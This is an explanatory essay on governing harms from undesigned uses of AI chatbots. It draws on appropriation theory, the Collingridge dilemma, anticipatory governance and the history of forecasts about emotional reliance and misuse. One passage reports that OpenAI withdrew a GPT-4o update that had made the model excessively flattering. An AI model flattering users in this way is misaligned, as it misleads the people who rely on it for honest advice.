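# Governing AI harms that arise from uses nobody designed

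## What it means for users to appropriate a technology

Appropriation is the process by which users fit a technology to their own purposes, including ones its makers did not plan. The idea comes from research on office software in the 1980s and 1990s, and historians have traced the same process in older machines. It matters for AI governance, the rules and practices by which developers and lawmakers try to limit harm, because the most widely used AI products have so little fixed purpose. People use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to draft letters and debug programs. They also confide in them, ask them whether to leave a spouse, and have them teach their children fractions. When one of these uses causes harm, there may be no defect to fix and no wrongdoer to punish.

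### Four sources of harm

Three invented cases illustrate harm from designed function, malfunction and misuse. In the first, a man subscribes to a companion chatbot, which its maker builds and sells for friendship, romance or role-play. It keeps him talking every evening, as the maker intended, and he stops seeing his friends. His harm comes from the designed function, meaning what the maker built and tested the product to do. In the second, an assistant malfunctions when a tenant asks it to summarise her lease. It invents a clause that lets her leave early, so she gives notice and loses her deposit. The third is a case of misuse, which covers any use that the maker forbids or that aims at harm. A swindler has an assistant write messages that appear to come from a bank, which its maker forbids, and his victims lose their savings.

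Suppose an office worker gets a general-purpose assistant for his email and one night tells it about his divorce. The reply is kind and sensible, and he comes back the next night. Within a few months he takes most of his troubles to it and has put off seeing a doctor about what is probably depression. Nothing in the terms of service forbids this, the maker neither planned nor tested for it, and each reply may be reasonable on its own. Using a general-purpose assistant for emotional support in this way is one of the clearest examples of an appropriated use of chatbots.

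These categories can overlap, and a use can move from one to another. If the assistant gave the office worker dangerous advice in the fourth month, that would be a malfunction within an appropriated use, but it would be hard to say what standard the reply failed to meet, because a maker that never tested for such conversations has probably not written one. The use becomes a designed function if the maker notices it and trains the model for it, and it becomes misuse if the maker bans it, even if the ban is one line in the terms of service and the user's behavior stays the same. The label alone is therefore little help in determining who could have prevented the harm.

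### How users remake a technology

The theory of appropriation grew out of mixed results from software for meetings. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of Minnesota began to study group decision support systems (GDSS), which committee members use at keyboards to list ideas, rate options and vote. Designers expected these systems to improve decisions, but they did so in only some of the early experiments. *The Minnesota GDSS Research Project* (DeSanctis, Poole and colleagues, 2008) reviews twenty years of this work and restates adaptive structuration theory, the explanation that Gerardine DeSanctis and Marshall Scott Poole had published in its fullest form in 1994.

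On their account, a technology has features and a spirit. Features are specific capabilities, such as a vote count or an anonymous list of ideas. The spirit is the designers' general intent, the values they built the system around. For the Minnesota software, these included shared leadership and rational discussion. Group members cannot observe the spirit directly, so they interpret it from how someone explains the system, from similar software they know, and from their own sense of what sort of group they are. Their interpretation guides which features they use and which they ignore, and they combine the features they use with their task, their deadlines and their leader's wishes. They start the next meeting from the resulting routine, so two groups with identical software can come to use it in increasingly different ways.

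A technology's features usually serve its spirit, but people can use them in ways that don't. Suppose designers meant a system to support careful deliberation, but a committee treats it as a way to shorten meetings. If the committee votes on each item at once, without deliberating, the voting feature still works perfectly. DeSanctis and Poole called use in keeping with the spirit faithful and use at odds with it unfaithful, or ironic. These terms describe how far a use departs from the designers' intent and don't assign blame. AURA Lab's *Adaptive Structuration Theory*, a teaching summary, gives a starker example, in which a team uses a tool for weighing ideas anonymously to rubber-stamp the manager's favourite option.

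Writers differ over how far a use must depart from the designers' intent to count as ironic. Griffin's textbook chapter, *Adaptive Structuration Theory*, applies the term only to uses that thwart the technology's original purpose. Barrett's *Technological appropriations as workarounds* (2018) applies it to any use the designers did not intend. The office worker's use is ironic only under Barrett's definition, because asking an assistant for help does not thwart its purpose. Griffin's definition would also exclude most of the other uses that make chatbots hard to govern.

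Orlikowski (2000), in *Using Technology and Constituting Structures*, argued that DeSanctis and Poole had still located too much social structure in the software. She took from the sociologist Anthony Giddens the view that social structure consists of rules and resources that exist only while people act on them. A voting procedure in the software is therefore only code until a group routinely votes with it. Orlikowski began instead from what people repeatedly do with a technology, and called the pattern that emerges a technology-in-practice. This pattern then guides their later use of the technology.

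Orlikowski's evidence came from Lotus Notes, a program for email and shared databases that went on sale in 1989. Its five developers, at a firm called Iris Associates, believed in collaboration and distributed control, and they used Notes that way while building it. A large consulting firm, which Orlikowski calls Alpha, bought thousands of copies so that consultants in different offices would stop solving the same problems twice. Most of the consultants she studied barely used it. She shadowed half a dozen managers and partners after their training and found that they used Notes for an average of two minutes a day. Some doubted that it would help their work. Others could not bill the time to a client, or feared that sharing what they knew would hurt their chances of promotion in a firm where people were either promoted or left. A smaller group used Notes regularly, but mostly as a faster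 substitute for the fax machine, to get ahead of their colleagues. Alpha's forty or so technical staff, who did not bill hours or face the same pressure to win promotion, traded problems and solutions in the shared databases.

Fifty customer-support specialists at a software company that Orlikowski calls Zeta logged their calls in a Notes database, which grew from about 4,000 entries in December 1992 to 35,000 two years later. By then they reported that searching it could resolve up to half of new problems. They also used the database in ways that nobody had asked for. They browsed one another's open cases and left unsolicited advice, and senior staff used old cases to train recruits.

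This evidence comes from a handful of sites, and Orlikowski warned that she had identified only the patterns she had been exposed to. The most informative comparison is between Alpha's technical staff and its consultants, who worked at the same firm with the same software. But they differed in both skill and incentives, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of one from the other. It does support the narrower conclusion that testing the program at Iris could hardly have revealed what Alpha's consultants would do with it, because many of their reasons came from Alpha's rules on billing and promotion.

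### Cars on farms, records in hospitals

People appropriate physical machines as well as software. *Users as Agents of Technological Change* (Kline and Pinch, 1996) describes how American farmers used cars to power farm equipment. In 1903 a Kansas farmer advised readers of the *Rural New Yorker* to block up the rear axle, run a belt over one wheel, and drive a corn sheller, a saw or a pump with it. Others ran cider presses and washing machines, and one rancher used a Cadillac to shear his sheep. In 1915 a farmer in Maine had used his car for so many jobs that the tax assessors could not decide whether it was a pleasure vehicle or agricultural machinery. Of 23 New York farm families interviewed for an oral-history project, seven remembered that they or their neighbours had used a car as a hay rake, pickup truck or power source.

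Manufacturers disagreed about how to respond to this. When the *Rural New Yorker* asked seven of them in 1906, six firmly opposed it, mainly because it could damage the engine or the differential gear. Ford was more tolerant, and for years its magazines printed stories of farmers sawing wood and even ploughing with the Model T. It was stricter with its dealers. In 1916 it told them they would lose their dealerships if they converted cars into trucks, and in 1917, just after releasing its own truck, it advised them not to sell truck-conversion kits. Kit sales kept rising, and in 1918 Ford warned owners that converting their cars would void their warranties. Kline and Pinch judge that better tractors and trucks probably did more than this pressure to curb such uses in the long run. Farm families were only beginning to buy the new tractors in large numbers by 1940.

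Farmers invented this use, but once Ford had advertised it for a decade, the company was partly responsible for it.

The farmers clearly gained, and appropriation often benefits users. Barrett surveyed 345 employees of a healthcare organisation that was moving from paper to electronic records. Employees who used the system in ways it wasn't designed for tended to think better of its advantages and of how well the switch had gone. Variety in how people across the organisation used the system was also associated with better opinions on both. Physicians were the least likely to hold either opinion. The survey covered only one organisation, and the regressions can't show which came first, since people who like a system may be more willing to experiment with it. Employees' good opinion of the software also doesn't establish that patients did better.

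Blijleven and colleagues (2017), in *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage*, are more guarded about the effects on patients. They observed and interviewed 47 physicians, nurses and clerks at a Dutch university hospital, and found both benefits and risks in workarounds, the informal practices staff use to get past a system's prescribed steps. Overriding an alert can get an urgent drug to a patient sooner. But working in emergency mode when there is no emergency skips security checks, and earlier researchers had linked workarounds to wrong doses and to drugs given to the wrong patient. Blijleven and colleagues add that when staff work around a problem instead of reporting it, the problem stays hidden from the people who could fix it. This applies well beyond hospitals. A rule that treated every undesigned use as a hazard would lose a good deal of value, but much of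 the harm would go unnoticed if regulation relied on users to complain.

### How far design decides the use

Theorists of appropriation accept that designers still shape use, by making some uses easy and others close to impossible. Orlikowski writes that recurrent use is "not infinitely malleable", because the physical properties of a thing always set limits. DeSanctis and colleagues describe a trade-off in restrictiveness, or how much freedom a system leaves its users. A very restrictive system tends to produce faithful use but is hard to adapt to the situation, while a looser one leaves room for both improvisation and ironic use.

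Markus and Silver (2008) observe in *A Foundation for the Study of IT Effects* that researchers widely adopted the concept of appropriation but largely neglected features and spirit, perhaps because of doubts like Orlikowski's about whether structure can exist inside an artefact. Markus and Silver think that explaining a technology's effects requires some such account of the technology itself. They propose describing it as a technical object with functional affordances (roughly, the actions it makes possible for a given group of users) and symbolic expressions (what it communicates to them).

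The best reply is that design makes some uses more likely but does not determine what people do. Notes made sharing easy for everyone at Alpha, yet most of the consultants did not share. Still, an assistant that answers sympathetically, at any hour and at any length, makes confiding easy and therefore more likely, whether or not anyone at the company intended this. Calling a use undesigned describes what the maker intended and tested. It does not settle who is responsible, because the maker's choices may still have made the use likely.

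### Why chatbots invite appropriation

Orlikowski expected techniques expressed in language to support the widest range of uses, software a narrower one, and hard-wired machines the narrowest. She added that integrating a technology into a larger system also narrows its range, so a computer at home is more malleable than an air traffic controller's workstation. By her reasoning, a general-purpose chatbot should support close to the widest range of uses, because it is software that people operate in language and many of them use it on its own.

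An assistant's lack of a fixed task is also a problem for the theory. A meeting system has a definite enough purpose that an observer can judge whether a given vote served it. AURA Lab reports the criticism that it is increasingly hard to justify assigning a single spirit to a flexible, frequently updated platform, and that judgments of faithfulness can become circular where the spirit is ambiguous. If an assistant's purpose is to help with whatever the user brings, then nearly every permitted request is faithful, including the office worker's, and faithfulness no longer distinguishes the uses the maker prepared for from the rest.

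Appropriating an AI assistant also takes less effort. The Kansas farmer needed a belt, a way to raise the axle and some mechanical skill, and Zeta's specialists had hands-on training in Notes. Anyone can turn an email assistant into a confidant with a sentence of ordinary language, and can do it gradually, without ever deciding to. Neighbours and dealers can't see the change, but it may leave a record on the developer's servers, from which researchers can estimate how many people use chatbots this way.

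Those servers give the developer a power that Ford never had. The developer can change the model's behaviour for every user overnight if it runs on machines the developer controls, as the best-known assistants do, but not if people have downloaded it to their own. This control makes a harmful use easier to correct, but an update can introduce a problem just as quickly, and a test of one version may be a poor guide to the next. Users' habits change more slowly than software. Orlikowski cites an earlier study she did with a colleague, which found that patterns of using new process technologies at work set quickly and then resisted change, even while operational problems continued. If the developer made the assistant decline all talk of divorce tomorrow, the office worker would still have spent months confiding in nobody else.

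## The Collingridge dilemma and its critics

Appropriation makes it hard to decide when to act. Before a company releases a product, nobody knows which uses people will invent for it, and by the time researchers have documented a harmful one, millions of people may rely on the product. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Birmingham, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a technology is easy to change before anyone knows its effects but hard to change by the time they do. Other scholars named this the Collingridge dilemma.

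### The information problem and the power problem

The information problem is that a new technology's harms are too uncertain to justify restricting it. Part of the uncertainty is technical, but much of it is about what people will do. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) explains that effects become evident only once companies have turned a technology into products and people have adjusted their behaviour around them. More laboratory testing can't remove the uncertainty about people. A developer could know exactly how its assistant answers a question about divorce and still not know that an office worker would talk to it about his troubles every night.

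The power problem comes later. In Collingridge's words, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). He attributed this to entrenchment, in which habits, investments and dependencies build up around a technology and make it hard to change. Other technologies come to depend on it, and companies and workers acquire an interest in its survival. Competition can worsen entrenchment, because firms that all expect the same future compete to improve one technology and stop considering alternatives. Scale can worsen it too. Collingridge looked for long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and found them in nuclear power, the US space shuttle, prefabricated tower blocks and large irrigation schemes.

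Electricity planning, one of Collingridge's own cases, shows how entrenchment can reinforce itself. Planners forecast high demand to be safe, then build large power stations to meet it. Consumers use more electricity because it is plentiful, so the forecast comes true and seems to justify the next round of building. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. The planners count only one kind of mistake, failing to supply the demand they predicted, so another large station always looks safer than small local generators or better insulation.

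Leaded petrol fits the dilemma less neatly, because scientists warned of the danger early. When General Motors first proposed adding lead to petrol, about a century ago, alarmed scientists urged the government to investigate, according to the BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?* Workers died at plants that made the additive. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told a conference that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease, and that conditions would worsen only gradually, as the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts. In the following decade one scientist, Robert Kehoe, dominated research on environmental lead, and his findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Collingridge, who supervised a thesis on the subject by McEvoy (1979), used the episode to show what can happen when a few experts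 control a field.

Firm evidence about children came half a century after the warnings. Sutton, in a history for *Chemistry World*, describes how Herbert Needleman collected thousands of discarded milk teeth and compared their lead content with the children's school records. Children in areas of heavy traffic had up to five times as much lead as those in leafy suburbs, and the more exposed children scored an average of four points lower on IQ tests. When his results began to appear in 1979, the Lead Industries Association asked Congress to abandon or delay legislation. *Ethyl lead gas history* treats the affair as an avoidable disaster. If so, ignorance was only part of the problem. People with relevant knowledge had given warnings early, but they lacked the power to make anyone act or pay for the research that would have settled the matter.

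### Collingridge's remedies

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge never called the dilemma insurmountable. He proposed several ways to deal with it, but Genus and Stirling found that later writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument.

Collingridge took from the philosopher Karl Popper the premise that people will make mistakes about technology however carefully they forecast. He therefore argued that they should prefer "corrigible" decisions, whose errors they can find and undo cheaply. (AI-safety researchers use the word differently, for a system that accepts correction.) He coined the term "control cost" for the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. Where nobody can estimate this cost in advance, he recommended options with low fixed costs, because less money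 is lost if they turn out badly.

Suppose a school wants an AI tutor for mathematics. It can make the decision corrigible by signing a contract for one term. It can keep its options open by retaining its human tutors, who can take over if the software fails. It can limit the harm from an error by starting with a single class. And it can look for errors by testing the pupils every month without the software, instead of waiting for a parent to complain. But the school pays more per pupil than it would under a five-year contract covering everyone, and if the tutor works well, most children get it late. Collingridge accepted this trade-off between flexibility and economies of scale.

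Actively searching for errors matters most when people use a system in ways nobody designed. The monthly test might show that pupils have learned less algebra than their homework suggests, because they have been getting the AI tutor to write out the answers. Nobody at the school or the software company planned this, and the pupils who do it have no reason to report it.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A company is about to release an assistant, and the probability that a harmful use will emerge is p = 0.2. If everyone leaves the harmful use alone, it will cost society 100. A regulator has three options:

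- It can restrict the product now, without knowing what the harmful use will be. This blind restriction costs 15 in lost benefits and averts half the harm.
- It can wait. If the harm appears, people suffer 20 before anyone acts, and the repair costs another 40.
- It can spend 4 now on monitoring and on keeping the product easy to change. This cuts the later cost of a harmful use from 60 to 18.

| Option | Cost if no harm emerges | Cost if harm emerges | Expected cost at p = 0.2 |
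| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict early | 15 | 65 | 25 |
| Wait | 0 | 60 | 12 |
| Monitor and stay flexible | 4 | 22 | 7.6 |

Monitoring beats waiting when 4 + 18p is less than 60p, so the probability p must exceed 4/42, or about 0.095. Early restriction never beats waiting, because 15 + 50p is less than 60p only if p exceeds 1.5, and a probability can't exceed 1.

If late repair becomes impossible, waiting leads to the full loss of 100 when the harm appears. Restriction then has the lower expected loss when 15 + 50p is less than 100p, which is true when p exceeds 0.3. At p = 0.2, restriction is still worse, with an expected loss of 25 compared with 20 for waiting. So the case for acting before the harms are known requires both an irreversible harm and a fairly high chance that it will occur.

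Monitoring saves 42 when it catches the harm, but when it misses, the regulator pays the full 60. At p = 0.2, the expected saving is 8.4 multiplied by the chance that monitoring succeeds, so monitoring that costs 4 has to succeed about 48% of the time to break even. On these numbers, a reporting system that catches one harmful use in five would waste money, even if it looked cheap beside a ban.

Collingridge would probably have objected to p, because he criticised methods that reduce deep ignorance to a single probability. Nobody can say how likely people are to put a new product to a harmful use that no one has yet thought of. But the two middle columns of the table don't depend on a probability. If no harm emerges, the regulator who monitored has wasted 4. If harm emerges, the regulator who waited loses 38 more than the one who monitored. Monitoring is therefore close to what Collingridge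 meant by a decision that is insensitive to error, in which a mistake makes little difference to the outcome.

### What the critics dispute

Parson thinks that the tension between knowledge and control is real, but that experience since the 1970s refutes the bleakest version of it. New technologies often carry familiar risks. For example, a new engine still emits gases that chemists understand, so regulators can set limits without waiting decades to learn its effects. Regulation of this kind usually lags, but it catches up. In other cases, strong control makes up for weak knowledge. Serious failures in nuclear power and civil aviation are hard to study because they are rare and complex. But competent organisations run these systems with several layers of protection, and almost nobody opposes strict safety rules in principle. Parson counts only one large-scale failure of a commercial reactor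 in the United States, at Three Mile Island in 1979, with no projected deaths from radiation.

Parson finds risks harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to a technology, which he expects most often with versatile technologies such as smartphones. Watching millions of separate users is difficult, and restricting what they do can infringe their liberty. He also places AI among technologies so loosely defined that a rule targeting them by name may restrict harmless products and miss dangerous ones. General-purpose chatbots have both problems, but they differ from smartphones in that most conversations pass through the servers of a few companies. Regulators therefore face some of the conditions in which Parson thinks knowledge is weakest, but control is concentrated, more as it is in aviation. People agree less than they do in aviation about what counts as a failure. They disagree,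 for example, about whether a lonely man who talks to an assistant every night is being helped.

Parson's remedies go further than Collingridge's. He wants assessors to speculate in a disciplined way about how people might use a new capability, and governments to accept some excessive control early on, provided they can loosen or tighten it later. His example is a gene-editing kit that costs about $200. Once thousands of hobbyists have one, he argues, governments that have not already intervened can only hope for the best. This corresponds to the case in the worked example where late repair is impossible. The example supports blind restriction much less where repair remains possible. Parson also acknowledges a political drawback, since his proposals would move some authority from elected bodies to technical experts.

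The time sequence itself is open to question. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power, and object that Collingridge never says precisely what he means by "early" and "late". They also think he pictures society as standing outside technology, like an engineer adjusting a machine. In their view, much modern research has practical purposes from the start, so assessors can examine those purposes while funders are still setting the agenda. This is a good answer for designed functions. An assessor could learn from a companion chatbot's business plan that it aims to keep people talking. But the plan for an email assistant would not mention depression, because discussing depression with it is a purpose that users add later.

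Liebert and Schmidt add that Collingridge's criteria, if taken seriously, might stop people from developing new technologies at all. That seems too strong for software, which a company can usually try out on a small scale. Genus and Stirling worry instead that the small steps Collingridge preferred may be too slow for a problem such as climate change, which calls for large changes soon.

Their more serious criticism concerns who exercises control. Collingridge wanted the groups that a technology affects to share power over it, each with a veto, but he did not explain how to identify those groups or give the weaker ones any influence. Identifying them is especially difficult when nobody designed the use. Nobody could have consulted the office worker about email software on behalf of people who confide in it, because nobody confided in it yet. A veto might also let one group take away a use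 that another values.

Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek (2019) argue in *Ethics from Within* that a technology can change the values by which people judge it, a difficulty that better forecasting would not remove. They studied online discussions of Google Glass, spectacles with a camera and a small display, and described how commenters worked out new meanings of privacy as they argued about the device. They propose following such changes as they happen. Online commenters are a self-selected group, and what they write about a new device may not predict what they will accept after years of living with it. Still, the possibility that values will change matters for any plan to wait for evidence. In the worked example, the harm is always 100, no matter who measures it or when. But if confiding in software becomes normal, people may report ten years from now that they are content with it, and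 researchers will have to ask whether the early fears were wrong or people's standards have changed.

### Overnight updates and fast adoption

Power stations take years to build and decades to replace, but developers can update chatbots on their own servers overnight. This greatly reduces the technical part of Collingridge's power problem, though not for open-weight models, which people download and run themselves.

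Cheaper repair makes waiting more attractive. If remote updates cut the cost of repair in the worked example from 40 to 5, waiting costs 25 if the harm appears, or 5 on average, which is less than any option in the table. But if people adopt the product so quickly that they suffer 60 instead of 20 before anyone recognises the harm, the average cost of waiting rises to 13, slightly more than it was before repair became cheaper. Spending 4 on monitoring that catches the harm at 20 would reduce the average total to 9. When adoption is fast, most of the cost therefore comes from late detection rather than repair, because an update cannot undo the harm people have already suffered.

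A recent product gives some idea of how quickly people can adopt a technology. In September 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal agent, software that acts on a user's behalf. The agent's designed function, which Meta described as helping people to meet their goals, is very broad. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

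An account is weak evidence of entrenchment, since people can open one out of curiosity and never return. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, drawing on internal data from a few weeks after the launch, reported that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, cited Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg as saying that by late October about a quarter of those who had set it up were using it every day. That would be some 2.5 million people. Six weeks is too short to establish whether they would find it hard to stop.

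What users connect to Muse is more informative. Many have linked it to their email or calendars, and some buy things through it using a service that connects to their bank accounts. Each link makes the agent more useful and harder to leave. Businesses may come to depend on it too, since Meta plans to charge them a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Meta is also building the computing capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years. This resembles the hedging circle, because a company that has paid for that much capacity has a strong reason to find uses for it.

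*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that where AI spreads quickly and one failure sets off others, a late intervention may no longer work even if it is better informed. It adds that human reviewers may be unable to keep up, so automated oversight may become necessary despite its own risks. The argument is based on how complex systems behave in general, and it applies better to cascading failures, such as those of a widely used trading tool, than to a habit that harms users one at a time.

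Collingridge was concerned with society's control over technology, but the ability to update an AI system belongs to its developer. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) calls an institution corrigible only if someone with a well-founded complaint can reach an authority that has to give reasons and has the practical power to change things. An advisory panel whose findings never reach the people in charge of deployment does not qualify. By this test, a company that can rewrite its assistant overnight may still be hard to correct if nobody outside it can require the change and users who dislike the change could leave for a competitor. Users can also resist changes, as some did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model they had become attached to.

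A developer also has to know what to fix. Zuckerberg said that a forthcoming version of Muse's secure environment will prevent even Meta from seeing what users do there. This would protect people who give an agent access to their email and bank accounts. Meta would still be able to update Muse overnight, but it would have much less evidence of which uses were doing harm.

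## Can harmful uses be foreseen?

Knowing a product's harmful uses before release helps when people adopt it faster than anyone can study it. Over the past 25 years, researchers have developed procedures for thinking ahead about new technologies, many of which they practised on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the atomic scale. Chatbots are a fair test of how much such thinking can achieve, because the first warning that people would trust them too readily dates from 1966.

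### Anticipation without prediction

Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, argue that good decisions about a technology don't require detailed predictions of how it will change society, which they accept nobody can make. Building codes and emergency plans, for example, greatly reduce hurricane damage even though nobody can say far in advance where a hurricane will strike. They propose that social scientists work beside laboratory researchers from the start of a project, on four tasks at once. The social scientists would study past technologies that resemble the new one, map who is researching what, track what the press and public think of the new technology, and bring researchers and laypeople together to discuss written scenarios. After these discussions, they would record whether the researchers changed their plans.

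One example is a tiny crystal that could float in dirty air and capture pollutants. Chemists might see a way to clean the air, while other people would probably ask what happens when they breathe the crystals in. The chemists can respond to that question much more cheaply before anyone has built a factory.

Anticipatory governance is a broader version of the same idea. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) describes how a centre at Arizona State University practised it on a $6.2 million grant. For foresight, the centre wrote short scenes about possible products, had scientists correct the technical errors, and gave them to classes and other groups to discuss. For public engagement, it ran a citizens' forum on human enhancement at six US sites in 2008. For integration, it trained ten doctoral students to work inside laboratories and raise social questions with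 the scientists. *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) had argued that these activities depend on one another. For example, citizens need scenarios to discuss, and scientists need to hear what citizens value.

Guston reports that one workshop on a device for detecting disease before symptoms appear led the device's developers to change the focus of their research. This is the centre's account of its own work, and it doesn't establish that the change prevented any harm. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), Guston concedes that the approach may not be a complete solution.

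The related idea of responsible innovation entered European policy in 2011. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe (2012), in *Responsible Research and Innovation*, recall that European Commission officials were still asking experts to help define it at the time. In 2013, the same researchers gave it four dimensions in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*. Anticipation means asking what might happen, reflexivity means examining one's own assumptions, inclusion means bringing in people outside the project, and responsiveness means being able to change course as a result.

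A British climate experiment shows why responsiveness matters. Researchers planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon a kilometre high, to test equipment that might one day spray reflective particles to cool the climate. Their funder made the test conditional on a review by an independent panel, and postponed it when the panel asked for more work. The team cancelled the test in 2012, partly because of a patent dispute. The panel was able to delay the test because the funder had agreed beforehand to wait for its review.

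All of this is harder to apply to uses that nobody designed. Guston and Sarewitz admit that it is hard to identify the people with a stake in a technology before the stakes are clear, and that early discussions may be too abstract to attract them. They suggest starting with projects that resemble existing controversies. A developer of an email assistant could follow that advice by studying earlier chatbots, and would learn more from them than from a panel of email users.

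### What the OECD asks governments to do

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Steering AI's Future*, apply anticipatory governance to AI for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They ask governments to agree on guiding values, gather intelligence about where AI is heading, involve the people it affects, keep regulation flexible and cooperate internationally. The intelligence would come from expert surveys, scenarios, trend data and scans for early signs of change. For flexible regulation, they recommend tools such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

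The OECD also runs an AI Incidents Monitor, which uses machine learning to find and classify news reports of harm. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the media probably makes its record incomplete and unrepresentative, and the OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. The record is likely to be least complete for private habits, because journalists won't report that a man talks to an assistant every night instead of seeing a doctor unless something terrible happens.

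The OECD's foresight work has a similar gap. An OECD expert group identified 38 possible future risks from AI, along with 21 benefits and 66 policy options, and in 2024 it published a shorter list of priorities. The ten priority risks include cyberattacks, surveillance, concentrated power, accidents in critical systems, and manipulation, which is grouped with disinformation and fraud as a threat to democracy and social cohesion. Emotional dependence on chatbots is not among the ten. Perset and colleagues would reply that foresight is meant to widen the range of futures that governments consider, not to predict the future. That is a reasonable aim for a ministry, but a developer has to decide which harms to test for before release.

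### Who foresaw emotional reliance on chatbots

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described the chatbot ELIZA in a 1966 paper. ELIZA picked out keywords in what a person typed and turned the sentence into a question or a prompt, as a psychotherapist might. Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that no human was replying. He thought it was dangerous that the program so easily created an illusion of understanding, because people might then credit it with judgement. In the same year, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues proposed a similar program as a treatment, and imagined one computer system handling several hundred patients an hour.

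In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was only a program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He had built ELIZA to study communication in ordinary language, so her wish for privacy was a small, early case of appropriation. He used this single anecdote to support a moral argument that people should not hand computers tasks requiring wisdom or compassion. He did not estimate how many people would confide in later programs or what would happen to them.

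By 2021, forecasters had much more evidence. Companion chatbots such as Replika already had millions of users, so a forecaster only had to guess that users' attachment to them would spread to general-purpose assistants. In December of that year, about a year before ChatGPT was released, Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which describes 21 risks. It warns that people who see a conversational system as human-like may rely on it too much, use it unsafely, or reveal private feelings and opinions to it. It identifies the mechanism but does not estimate how common the harm would be.

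OpenAI gave a more specific warning later, in its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a document on the model's risks and testing. In a passage on emotional reliance, OpenAI reported that some early testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as telling it that this was their last day together. OpenAI wrote that users might form social relationships with the model and need less human company, which could help lonely people but might damage healthy relationships. It promised further study. By then GPT-4o had been available in ChatGPT for three months, although the new voice mode that most concerned OpenAI had reached only a small group of users.

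OpenAI followed up with research, which it published with the MIT Media Lab in March 2025. But the forecast had little influence on releases. The company's rules at the time tied release to risk ratings in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Emotional reliance was not one of them, so no finding about it could have delayed the model under those rules.

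In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It later admitted that its release tests had not specifically covered such flattery. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. In October 2025, fourteen months after the system card, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models.

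Forecasters therefore foresaw this kind of use and why it would happen, but not its scale, its timing or who would be harmed. OpenAI's system card mentioned lonely people only as possible beneficiaries. Searching backwards from a known harm also makes the forecasts look better than they were, because it is easy to pick the right entry from a list of 21 once the harm is known. A reader in 2021 could not have known which entries were worth testing. Even long lists are incomplete, since researchers have found harms in Reddit posts that were missing from the experts' lists.

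### A forecast that did delay a release

OpenAI had once acted firmly on a forecast, but that forecast was about misuse. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and published only a version about a twelfth of that size. It feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August while outside researchers studied the risks, and the full model in November.

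Some of this research supported the concern. In a Cornell University survey, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the version released in May. But the version released in August scored 6.72, so withholding the full model provided very little protection. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Nothing dramatic followed OpenAI's release of the full GPT-2 model, probably because it was not yet useful enough to the people OpenAI was worried about. The delay is a less likely explanation, because two graduate students had already published their own replica of the full model in August, and nothing dramatic followed that either. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns that used its newer models, none of which appeared to have gained much of an audience as a result.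 The forecast was right about the kind of misuse, but it was about five years early and, judging by those campaigns, too pessimistic about the effect.

OpenAI's review, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), reports that the company first organised its safeguards around the dangers it expected, such as misleading political content, but then found people misusing GPT-3 in a much wider range of ways. It had not anticipated some of these misuses, or had not expected them to be so common. Examples include spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. So forecasts of misuse can miss or underestimate uses, as forecasts of appropriated use can, even though malicious people have fairly predictable aims.

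The two forecasts differed most in how much OpenAI stood to lose by acting on them. OpenAI lost little by holding back GPT-2 for nine months, because the model was built for research and had no paying customers. Making GPT-4o less pleasant to confide in could have driven away people who used it every day.

### The objection to speculation

Some critics think ethicists spend too much effort on imagined futures. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) describes a pattern of argument that starts with a possibility and ends by treating it as a fact that demands action. His clearest example concerns ageing. One can legitimately ask whether withholding immortality would amount to murder if people ever learned to conquer ageing. But some advocates drop the condition and claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, even though nobody is any closer to immortality.

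Nordmann objects that such arguments rest on credulity about what is technically possible, use up scarce ethical attention, and raise questions that do not make sense. He develops the last point in a later essay, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*. He argues there that people in a transformed future will have built the technology into their lives and values, so judging it for them now is paternalistic.

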